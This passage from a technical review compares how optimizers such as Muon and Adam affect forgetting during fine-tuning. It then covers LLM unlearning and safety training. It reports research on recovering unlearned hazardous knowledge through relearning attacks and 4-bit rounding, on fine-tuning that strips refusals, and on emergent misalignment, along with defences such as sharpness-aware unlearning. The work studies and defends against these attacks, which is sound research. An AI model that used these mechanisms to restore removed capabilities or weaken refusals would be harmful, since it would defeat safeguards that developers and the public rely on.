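A two-weight model shows how this can work. Suppose it already gives the right output for an old input $x$, and fine-tuning must raise its output by 1 for a new input $z = (2, 1)$. The theorems of Qu and colleagues imply that sign descent then adds $(\frac{1}{3}, \frac{1}{3})$ to the weights, and Muon adds $(0.4, 0.2)$. Both changes fit the new example exactly. The table gives the damage, $\frac{1}{2}(\Delta W x)^2$, for three old inputs of length one.

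| Old input | Sign descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| (0, 1) | 0.056 | 0.020 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.111 | 0.090 |

Muon does less damage when the old input is spread evenly, as activations tend to be in Muon models. Sign descent does less damage when the old input is sparse and its large entry is in the same position as the new input's. If the large entries are in different positions, as in the second row, Muon does less damage even when the old input is sparse. The argument therefore holds only if old and new text strongly activate the same channels. This is plausible for language models, where a few channels often have much larger activations than the rest.

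The theorem avoids such cases by assuming that the inequality is nearly an equality. It also treats fine-tuning as one step along the initial gradient and calculates each layer's damage separately before adding the results, a method that Granziol and Juarev found can be very inaccurate. Liu and colleagues measured the activations that motivate the theory, but not the curvature along their fine-tuning updates. Their experiments are much stronger evidence that matching helps than that this mechanism explains why.

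### Learning in two larger models

Qu and colleagues pretrained two 561-million-weight models on about 11 billion tokens, one with Muon and one with Adam. They tuned Adam to give the models similar benchmark scores. On CORE, which combines several benchmarks, the Muon model scored 0.21 and the Adam model scored 0.19. They then fine-tuned both on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the best perplexity on held-out articles, divided by the same model's perplexity before fine-tuning and averaged over three seeds.

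| Fine-tuning method | Muon-pretrained model | Adam-pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Full, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Full, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

With full fine-tuning, the matching optimizer again did better on both models, by 0.023 for the Muon model and 0.009 for the Adam model. These figures measure how well the models learned the new text, not how much they forgot, so they complement the GPT-2 results.

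The learning-rate sweeps suggest that a mismatched optimizer has to take smaller steps. Adam's best rate for full fine-tuning was 0.03 on the Adam model but 0.009 on the Muon model. Muon's best rate was 0.9 on the Muon model and 0.5 on the Adam model. Since 0.9 was the highest rate in the sweep, a higher rate might have worked better for Muon on its own model, which would widen the gap.

Qu and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers makes the model more sensitive to strong updates, which disrupt what it learned in pretraining. Higher curvature along the mismatched optimizer's path would have the same effect. But the curvature of the new task's loss limits learning, while forgetting depends on the curvature of the pretraining loss, and Qu and colleagues didn't measure either one.

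### Adam and Muon on Llama-2-7B

Both teams also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-weight model, which was pretrained with Adam. Liu and colleagues trained it on MetaMathQA at several learning rates and found that full fine-tuning with AdamW gave a better tradeoff than Muon or LoRA. Qu and colleagues used 100,000 examples from the same dataset and, for each method, chose the learning rate that gave the best math score. The table shows accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K and average accuracy on five commonsense and science benchmarks unrelated to the new task.

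| Method | Math | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 63.5 |
| Full, Adam | 61.66 | 56.8 |
| Full, Muon | 57.37 | 55.4 |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.64 | 57.7 |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.57 | 56.9 |

Models fully fine-tuned with Muon learned less mathematics than those fine-tuned with Adam and also forgot more, so better retention doesn't explain their lower math score. Qu and colleagues left out two commonsense benchmarks on which fine-tuning improved scores, so the averages overstate the loss across all seven benchmarks.

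Using Muon reduced performance more on some tasks than on others. After fine-tuning on code, the model solved 35.57% of programming problems with Adam and 34.35% with Muon, a gap no larger than the variation between seeds. After general instruction training, the two optimizers performed equally well on commonsense questions. Qu and colleagues don't know what makes a task more or less sensitive to the choice of optimizer.

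No comparable model pretrained with Muon was available, so neither team could check whether Muon pretraining reverses the ranking at this size. Muon might therefore still be worse than Adam at learning mathematics from a small dataset, whichever optimizer was used for pretraining. The GPT-2 experiments give some reason to take this possibility seriously.

Muon could also have caused more forgetting by moving the weights further, without moving them in steeper directions. In the math runs, it moved them 2.37 times as far from their original values as Adam did. If the directional curvature had been equal, the second-order expansion would predict 5.6 times the damage to the pretraining loss. The drop in commonsense scores was only 1.2 times as large (8.1 points compared with 6.7), but benchmark scores follow the loss too loosely for this to show that curvature was lower along Muon's path. In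 the instruction runs, where the two optimizers scored equally, Muon moved the weights only 0.8 times as far as Adam.

### When LoRA helps

The two teams seem to disagree about LoRA. Qu and colleagues recommend it when the fine-tuning optimizer differs from the pretraining one, because it reduced the perplexity gap between the two optimizers by 39% on their Muon model and 78% on their Adam model. Liu and colleagues found that LoRA gave a worse tradeoff than full fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer.

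The gap between two optimizers can shrink because the worse one improves or because the better one gets worse, and Qu and colleagues' perplexities include both cases. On the Muon-pretrained model, LoRA improved the result of the mismatched optimizer, Adam, from 0.739 to 0.733. On the Adam-pretrained model, LoRA made both optimizers' results worse, and the gap closed mainly because Adam's result worsened more. Full fine-tuning with the matching optimizer had the best perplexity on both models, which agrees with Liu and colleagues.

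The same holds for Llama-2-7B. When trained on mathematics, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning with either optimizer. It learned more than full fine-tuning with Muon, the mismatched optimizer, but less with Adam. On code, LoRA scored 27.85% with Adam and 29.47% with Muon, much worse than full fine-tuning in both cases. Qu and colleagues also tested image classification and language understanding, and across all 14 tasks LoRA reduced Adam's lead over Muon by an average of 0.72 percentage points. That average measures the gap between the optimizers, so it doesn't show that LoRA gave better models.

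LoRA is known for the same pattern as Adam, learning less and forgetting less. Biderman and colleagues reported this in 2024, comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning at the learning rate that was best for each. Liu and colleagues reproduced the result on Llama-2-7B, but when they lowered the learning rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA. In their GPT-2 experiments, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave better tradeoffs. The forgetting scores of Qu and colleagues come from the learning rates with the best math scores, so they don't show whether full Adam fine-tuning at a lower rate would beat LoRA on both measures.

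Qu and colleagues suggest that LoRA helps a mismatched optimizer because it limits how much the update can change the model. They prove a version of this for a simplified LoRA that trains only one of its two matrices. They compare each optimizer's update with the smallest one that fits the new example, measuring size in the other optimizer's norm. In the example with $z = (2, 1)$, the largest entry is 0.4 in Muon's update and 0.333 in sign descent's, so Muon's update is 1.2 times as large as necessary in sign descent's norm. With a LoRA of rank $r$, Muon's update is at most $r$ times as large as necessary in sign descent's norm, and sign descent's is at most $\sqrt{r}$ times as large as necessary in Muon's norm. At rank 1, the two optimizers make the same update.

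If this is right, LoRA should help a mismatched optimizer less as the rank rises. When fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on mathematics, LoRA with Muon did at least as well as LoRA with Adam at low and moderate ranks, but it got worse at high ranks while Adam kept improving. The results on forgetting fit the prediction less well. At a fixed learning rate, forgetting rose with every increase in rank under Adam, but at first fell under Muon. The gap between the two nearly vanished at ranks of 32 to 64, and beyond that forgetting rose faster under Muon. A lower rank limits the update more tightly, but it therefore doesn't always protect the model better.

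Anyone who can choose the optimizer should use the pretraining one and tune the learning rate for the retention they need. LoRA is most useful when memory is limited or the optimizer has to change.

### Muon's features and reasoning tasks

Fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer gives the best result for a particular pretrained model, but it doesn't determine which pretrained model is the better starting point. Liu and colleagues compared a model pretrained and fine-tuned with AdamW to one pretrained and fine-tuned with Muon. Before fine-tuning, the Muon model had a lower loss on all three new tasks, by 0.25 on Alpaca, 0.31 on MetaMathQA and 0.26 on Magicoder. After fine-tuning, it had a clearly better tradeoff on Alpaca and a slightly better one on Magicoder, but a slightly worse one on MetaMathQA, where its initial advantage had been largest.

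They suspect that models trained with Muon memorize examples before learning the patterns behind them, which would do the most harm on small datasets that teach a new skill. To test this, they trained GPT-2 models on 40 million tokens, with the tokens shuffled in about half the passages. A model can reproduce a shuffled passage only by memorizing it, but can use general patterns of language to help predict the others. They gave each model 128 tokens from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next eight exactly.

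| Optimizer | Normal passages | Shuffled passages | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 44.8% | 12.2% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 49.8% | 7.0% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.310 |

Models trained with Muon reproduced more of the shuffled text and less of the normal text than models trained with the other optimizers, as the hypothesis predicts. But the normal passages also came from the training data, so the test doesn't measure whether a model applies a pattern to new text. The models also had very different training losses, and none of them had been pretrained. The experiment makes the explanation plausible but doesn't connect it to the math result.

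Ruan, Zhang and colleagues reached a more favourable view of Muon in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (June 2026). They pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 and 354 million weights using either Muon or Adam, then fine-tuned all of them with Adam on the instruction datasets Alpaca, Dolly and WizardLM. The Muon models had lower perplexity on every dataset at both sizes, even though only the Adam models were fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain them.

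This is consistent with the mismatch results because Ruan and colleagues compare two pretrained models under the same optimizer, while the mismatch results compare two optimizers on the same pretrained model. Qu and colleagues' unscaled perplexities show both effects. After full fine-tuning with Adam, the model pretrained with Muon reached 14.84, ahead of the Adam model's 14.95 despite the mismatch. When fine-tuned with Muon instead, the Muon model reached 14.38.

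Ruan and colleagues' results also conflict less with those of Liu and colleagues than the title suggests. Both teams found that Muon performed well on instruction data, and Ruan and colleagues did not test a dataset devoted to mathematics. They gave the optimizers equal training budgets but did not match the models' losses, so part of Muon's advantage may come from a better starting point.

Ruan and colleagues attribute the advantage to more varied features. They measured the effective rank of the hidden states, which estimates how many directions the activations use. Averaged over layers, it was 16.0 for Muon and 11.1 for Adam in the smaller GPT-2. In a small image transformer it was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. For a one-layer classifier with idealized optimizers and data, they also proved that Muon produces a higher effective rank than Adam at the same loss.

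These results don't measure forgetting. In their image experiments, Ruan and colleagues trained only a new linear classifier on top of the pretrained network, whose weights stayed fixed. Their robustness tests blurred images and misspelled text, which changed the inputs but not the weights. A model that transfers well by these tests can still be fragile under full fine-tuning.

### Learning several tasks in sequence

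Pascanu and colleagues report two small experiments on forgetting with Shampoo, which, like Muon, treats each weight matrix as a whole. In the first, a network with one hidden layer learned three versions of the MNIST digits in turn, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. In each of ten trials, SGD, AdamW and Shampoo started from the same weights, with settings tuned separately for each optimizer. After the third version, the Shampoo networks had the best average accuracy over all three.

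In the second experiment, a two-layer network trained for one pass on the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, the network ended up accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, it also forgot, but kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate the difference.

Pascanu and colleagues argue that SGD and Adam don't account for how a change in one weight alters the gradient of another. They say this makes training overshoot and correct itself, which spreads each task over more of the network than it needs. Shampoo accounts for some of these interactions, so it should leave more of the network free for later tasks. In the first experiment, the Shampoo network's hidden activations did occupy fewer dimensions. Ruan and colleagues, however, associate good transfer with activations that occupy more dimensions. The two views are compatible if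 lower-dimensional features protect old tasks and higher-dimensional ones help with new tasks, but neither team tested both properties in the same networks.

Each task sequence used one optimizer throughout, so Shampoo's advantage could come from the solution it found for the first task, from how it changed that solution later, or from both. Switching between Shampoo and Adam after the first task would separate these possibilities. In the first experiment, stopping training on each task at the best test accuracy limited overfitting, but it didn't guarantee that the networks trained with different optimizers had learned each task equally well.

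### One model with different curvatures

A single measure of each pretrained model's flatness cannot by itself explain the reversal in the GPT-2 experiments. Suppose each model had the same curvature $\kappa$ in every direction, and each fine-tuning optimizer moved the weights the same distance $d$ on both models to reach a given loss on the new task. The damage would be $\frac{1}{2}\kappa d^2$, so the optimizer with the smaller $d$ would cause less forgetting on both models. But AdamW caused less forgetting on one model and Muon on the other. The distance, the curvature along the update, or both must therefore depend on the combination of pretrained model and fine-tuning optimizer.

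The trace of the Hessian, its largest eigenvalue and the damage from random noise are fixed before fine-tuning begins, so they can't predict which fine-tuning optimizer will cause less forgetting. They may still help to compare models that go through the same fine-tuning. Robustness to fine-tuning depends on both the pretrained weights and the update that follows. Li and colleagues' ranking of AdamW and Muon models under random noise could therefore hold with one fine-tuning optimizer and reverse with the other.

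The same caution applies to the SAM experiments of Watts and colleagues, which used AdamW for both pretraining and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same models with Muon would move the weights in other directions, and SAM may have flattened the loss by a different amount in those directions.

Flatness could still explain the mismatch if the pretraining loss curves less along the matching optimizer's updates. Testing this would require measuring distance and directional curvature for all four combinations of pretraining and fine-tuning optimizer, at the same loss on the new task. Qu and colleagues reported distances only for Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam, and neither team measured the curvature.

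## Optimizer effects on unlearning and safety training

Unlearning means deliberately making a model forget something without retraining it from scratch. For example, a developer may want a model to stop reciting a copyrighted book or answering questions about dangerous biology. Unlearning is robust if the forgetting survives later changes to the weights. Later fine-tuning can also undo safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In both cases, the optimizer used to train the behaviour may differ from the one used to change the weights later.

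### How unlearning works and comes undone

Most methods minimize a sum of two losses,

$$\ell_f(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model no longer produces the unwanted content. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary prediction loss on data the model should still handle well, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The simplest forget loss is the prediction loss with its sign reversed. It has no lower limit, so training can keep damaging the model long after the content is gone. Negative preference optimization (NPO) avoids this by comparing the model with its original version:

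$$\ell_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push against a passage drops to about 1.3% of its initial strength once the passage's log-probability has fallen by 50.

Rounding a model's weights can restore unlearned knowledge. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models that had undergone unlearning with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after 4-bit rounding. They attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. To protect other abilities, unlearning normally uses learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for pretraining Llama3-8B. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to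 0.31 and the allowed values are 0.1 apart, both round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the allowed values are about 0.006 apart, so the two weights round to different values.

This explanation suggests making the weight changes larger, and neither the explanation nor the remedy involves flatness. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, made larger changes by using LoRA, which tolerated learning rates of 0.0001 or more, and merging the result into the weights before rounding. In one test on Llama-2-7B, the 4-bit model's score on retained knowledge rose from 50.2 to 58.1. Rounding doesn't always restore unlearned content. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a model in which 4-bit rounding restored none of it.

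The other threat is relearning, in which further training restores knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. A small part of the forgotten data is often enough, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that harmless data can do it too. This may again be because unlearning changes the weights only slightly. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests that the weights often stay so close to their old values that even unrelated fine-tuning can push them back. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that come to suppress the knowledge without removing it.

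### The same objective with different optimizers

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, kept the unlearning objective fixed and changed the optimizer. They ranked optimizers by how much information they use. Sophia, a second-order method, estimates curvature as well as the gradient. Adam uses the gradient, and 1-bit Adam keeps only the sign of each entry in Adam's update. Gradient-free methods use only loss values.

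Sophia, Adam and 1-bit Adam gave similar results with NPO before the weights were rounded. Rounding to 4 bits undid less of the forgetting in the 1-bit Adam model than in the Adam model, and it undid the most in the Sophia model. The table shows results for a 7-billion-weight model that had to forget BBC news articles. Verbatim memory measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage from the forgotten articles matches the original text. Retained knowledge measures how well the model answers questions about articles it should still know.

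| Unlearning method | Verbatim memory | After 4-bit rounding | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.4 | 34.2 | 55.2 |
| Adam | 0.9 | 34.0 | 43.4 |
| 1-bit Adam | 0.7 | 14.4 | 42.3 |
| Adam with SAM | 0.0 | 19.5 | 35.2 |
| Gradient-free | 21.3 | 17.3 | 41.2 |
| Hybrid | 8.9 | 8.4 | 38.9 |

After rounding, the Adam model reproduced as much verbatim text as the rounded original, so by this measure rounding had undone the unlearning. The fairest comparison is between Adam and 1-bit Adam, because their models scored nearly the same before rounding. On a second task, forgetting the Harry Potter books, 1-bit Adam again did better after rounding (30.7 compared with 48.5 for Adam), but even before rounding its model had lost much more of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

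Larger weight changes could explain 1-bit Adam's advantage. At a given learning rate, it moves every weight by the full step, while Adam moves a weight less if its gradients keep changing sign. The 1-bit Adam weights have therefore probably moved further, and more of them would cross a rounding boundary. Lang and colleagues instead argue that taking signs acts as a denoiser, mapping slightly altered weights to the same value. But the method takes signs of the updates, not of the weights, so it doesn't restrict the finished weights to a set of fixed values.

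Gradient-free optimization resisted relearning best among the single optimizers, but its initial unlearning was weaker. The next table gives scores on the Harry Potter task before and after 100 steps of relearning. All models used NPO.

| Unlearning method | Forgotten knowledge, before | After | Retained knowledge, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0 | 34.8 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| 1-bit Adam | 0 | 25.8 | 35.9 | 52.5 |
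| Adam with SAM | 0 | 22.5 | 35.2 | 46.0 |
| Gradient-free | 23.9 | 16.4 | 36.6 | 21.1 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0 | 54.8 | 38.5 |

The hybrid method alternates between 20 steps with Adam and 20 gradient-free steps on this task (50 of each on the news task), and always ends with a gradient-free round. Adam provides accurate unlearning, and the gradient-free steps are meant to make it robust. Giving Adam more steps than the gradient-free optimizer reduced robustness, while giving it fewer slightly weakened the initial unlearning. The hybrid took 22 minutes, compared with 19 for Adam and 36 for SAM.

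A score of zero after relearning may partly reflect a general loss of the ability to answer questions rather than resistance to relearning. As the last two columns show, the hybrid model lost 16 points of retained knowledge during relearning and the gradient-free model lost 15, while the Adam model lost fewer than three. The hybrid model also scored 28.4 on HellaSwag and 23.5 on ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice tests on which guessing gives about 25. The original model scored 50.0 and 37.3. Unlearning with Adam did almost as much harm (31.0 and 27.3), so on this task neither method left a generally useful model.

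The news task did less harm to general ability, and the hybrid's advantage there was smaller and less consistent. With the sign-reversed forget loss in place of NPO, verbatim memory after rounding was 19.0 for the hybrid and 11.8 for 1-bit Adam. In tests on hazardous biology, the hybrid resisted relearning better than Adam, 1-bit Adam and SAM, but the purely gradient-free model resisted it better than the hybrid when relearning went on longer.

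### Smoothing and separate basins

A gradient-free optimizer estimates the slope by stepping a short distance $\mu$ forwards and backwards along random directions $u_i$:

$$\widehat{\nabla} f(\theta) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(\theta + \mu u_i) - f(\theta - \mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i.$$

On average, this estimate follows the gradient of a smoothed loss, the mean of $f$ over nearby weights, so it favours flat regions, as training under random noise does. In the toy network with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$, small noise of standard deviation $s$ adds about $s^2$ to the average loss at $(1, 1)$ and $2.1s^2$ at $(2, 0.5)$, so the smoothed loss is lower at the flatter point, $(1, 1)$.

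Lang and colleagues also tested this explanation by minimizing a noise-smoothed loss with ordinary gradients. If smoothing were the whole cause, this should have matched the gradient-free result. With NPO on the Harry Potter task, verbatim memory after rounding was 34.5 for the smoothed loss, 16.2 for the gradient-free optimizer and 48.5 for Adam, so smoothing seems to explain at most part of the difference. The gradient-free and hybrid runs also used higher learning rates (0.00001 to 0.00005, compared with 0.000005 to 0.00001 for the others), so their weights may have moved further. Without measurements of distance and curvature, one can't tell how much either contributed.

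Gradient-free optimization may lead to a different basin from Adam. In a test of linear mode connectivity, memory and knowledge scores stayed about the same along the straight line from the Adam solution to the signSGD or 1-bit Adam solution, but changed along the line to the gradient-free solution. This result concerns the purely gradient-free models, not the hybrid ones.

The test is weaker evidence than it seems because it requires the scores to stay constant along the line between the models, and the Adam and gradient-free models had different scores to begin with (0 and 20.7 for verbatim memory of the books). They can therefore fail the test even if no barrier lies on that line. A separate basin also isn't necessary for robustness, since 1-bit Adam was more robust to rounding than Adam while apparently sharing its basin.

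### Sharpness-aware unlearning

SAM offers a more direct test of flatness, because the base optimizer stays the same. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied it only to the forget loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximum represents someone trying to restore the knowledge with a small weight change. A model that does well on this objective still predicts the forgotten text poorly after any such change.

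The experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta and multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores about 25%. The table shows the model's accuracy on these questions before and after it was retrained on a few of the examples it had unlearned. Lower accuracy is better. The experiments also included four other ways of smoothing the loss.

| Unlearning method | Before | 20 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes | 60 examples, one pass |
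|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |
| NPO with random noise | 26% | 35% | 58% | 59% |
| NPO with curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 48% | 57% |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 57% | 60% |

SAM slowed relearning considerably and lowered general knowledge only slightly, from 44% on the MMLU exam with plain NPO to 42%. But retraining on 60 examples still restored most of the unlearned knowledge. The benefit was smaller on the news task, where verbatim memory after relearning was 51.5 with SAM and 56.6 without it, compared with 58.3 for the original model. On the Harry Potter task, a weight perturbation of $\rho = 0.01$ reduced verbatim memory after relearning from 67.5 to 58.4. A perturbation of 0.1 reduced it further, to 53.0, but retained knowledge fell from 34.7 to 23.9.

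Fan and colleagues support the flatness explanation with slices of the loss surface. On the forgotten data, the loss changed sharply around the plain NPO model and slowly around the smoothed ones. On the retained data, the surfaces looked similar. But these slices follow two random directions, and relearning doesn't move the weights at random, so the loss may change differently during relearning.

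The experiment with RMU is more persuasive because it compares different amounts of smoothing under one unlearning method. RMU edits only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32. Applying SAM's weight perturbation to layers 1 to 7, instead of only the edited layers, gave a smoother loss surface and better resistance to relearning. RMU was still easier to reverse than NPO with SAM, probably because relearning can change layers that the defence did not cover.

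In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) flatten the loss on both retained and forgotten data. They require the loss on forgotten data to stay above a chosen threshold, and reduce the pressure to forget once the model meets it. For retained data they consider the nearby weights with the highest loss, and for forgotten data those with the lowest, where the knowledge is easiest to recover. They also keep separate AdamW running averages for forgetting and retaining, so that gradients from one task don't distort steps for the other. They caution that robustness to small weight changes alone does not imply resistance to recovery attacks.

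### Protecting safety training with a flat loss

The same idea can protect refusals. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, consider a company that safety-trains a model and then fine-tunes it on data from customers, some of which may be harmful. During safety training, they penalize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi - \theta\|_2 \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\phi),$$

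where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful answers. The penalty is the largest amount by which a short move could make such answers easier to produce. Ordinary safety training runs alongside it and keeps $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ high.

For small $\rho$, the penalty is approximately $\rho\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\|_2$, so "flat" here means a gentle slope at a point where the loss is high, not low curvature at a minimum. Harmful examples then produce small gradients when fine-tuning begins, and the model learns from them slowly.

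The full method also gives less weight to suspicious examples during fine-tuning and adds a second refusal loss. Nguyen and colleagues tested these parts by adding them in turn, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. With ordinary safety training, 23.9% of the model's answers to malicious prompts were harmful after fine-tuning. The flatness penalty alone reduced this to 13.0% and raised accuracy in mathematics from 10.9% to 16.0%. Adding the example weights reduced harmful answers to 4.4%, and adding the refusal loss as well reduced them to 1.2%.

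Flatness thus accounts for about half of the total improvement in this sequence. The penalty's strength adapts at each step, but this may not matter, because an earlier method called Booster, which uses the same update with a constant strength, had a harmful score of 9.1% in the same setting. Even the full method began to fail clearly when the fine-tuning learning rate reached 0.0001.

The experiment shows that a flatness penalty can make refusals harder to remove. Because both training stages used AdamW with LoRA, it does not show whether another optimizer would produce more durable refusals or remove them faster.

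### How fine-tuning can bend towards sensitive weights

Harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals too. Springer and colleagues explain this with their theory that a fine-tuning path can start out perpendicular to the steep directions and then bend towards them. They name three conditions:

1. Nearly all the curvature that matters for safety lies in a few directions.
2. The first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component along them.
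3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later gradients towards them.

For gradient descent with very small steps, the weights after a short time $t$ are

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3),$$

where $g$ is the initial fine-tuning gradient and $\nabla g$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The first term is the initial direction and the second is the bend. If $g$ already points partly along a sensitive direction, the damage grows like $t^2$, instead of the $t^4$ that comes from the bend alone. Defences that merely remove the sensitive part of the first gradient would miss the bend.

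Springer and colleagues' theorem does not fully support their claim that the resulting damage is "structurally inevitable", because it applies only for a short time and only if all three conditions hold. If the initial overlap has size up to $\varepsilon$ and the bend has strength $\gamma$, their lower bound on the movement is $\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t$, apart from higher-order terms. This bound is negative until $t$ exceeds $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, so it guarantees no movement before then.

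The second condition may also fail in practice. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that gradients for safety and for the new task point in conflicting directions, which would make the faster $t^2$ route available from the start.

The choice of optimizer can have the same effect. Suppose the fine-tuning gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the sensitive direction is $(1, -2)$, which is perpendicular to it. Gradient descent initially does no damage. Sign descent moves along $(1, 1)$, and 10% of the squared length of that step lies along the sensitive direction. Adam, Lion and Muon also reshape the gradient, so their updates can do damage even when the gradient is perpendicular to the sensitive direction. Springer and colleagues didn't compare optimizers, so the size of this effect in language models is unknown.

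### Emergent misalignment under four optimizers

Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Springer and colleagues found that training two small models on risky financial advice or bad medical advice made them about as harmful on unrelated requests as training on openly harmful examples did.

A June 2026 study compared misalignment in Qwen3 models of four sizes after fine-tuning with four optimizers, on four datasets and at two batch sizes. Misalignment varied sevenfold between optimizers, with Muon lowest and Lion highest. The differences remained when models were compared at the same loss, so lower misalignment was not simply the result of learning less during fine-tuning.

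Here the optimizer changes an existing model, whereas in the unlearning experiments it trained the behaviour under test. The result therefore doesn't show that a model pretrained or safety-trained with Muon would be harder to misalign. It also contrasts with the mismatch experiments on forgetting, because if Qwen3 was pretrained with Adam, as most open models were, the mismatched optimizer did the least harm. Both findings can hold, because a model may keep its old knowledge and still apply a bad lesson too widely.

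The study's proposed mechanism is based on the singular values of the weight update, which Muon makes nearly equal at each step. A regularizer provides a test of this mechanism. SGD doesn't fit the pattern, however, so singular values can't be the whole explanation.

A flat spectrum describes the change to the weights, while a flat minimum describes the loss around them. In a layer with two inputs, where old text activates only the first, with a value of 1, the damage from an update is $\frac{1}{2}\|\Delta W x\|_2^2$, as in Liu and colleagues' account of forgetting. The table compares three updates of equal length.

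| Update | Singular values | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over both inputs | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.005 |
| First input only | 0.141, 0 | 0.010 |
| Second input only | 0.141, 0 | 0 |

The loss surface is the same in all three cases. The update with a flat spectrum produces neither the worst outcome nor the best, and two updates with identical singular values do very different amounts of damage.
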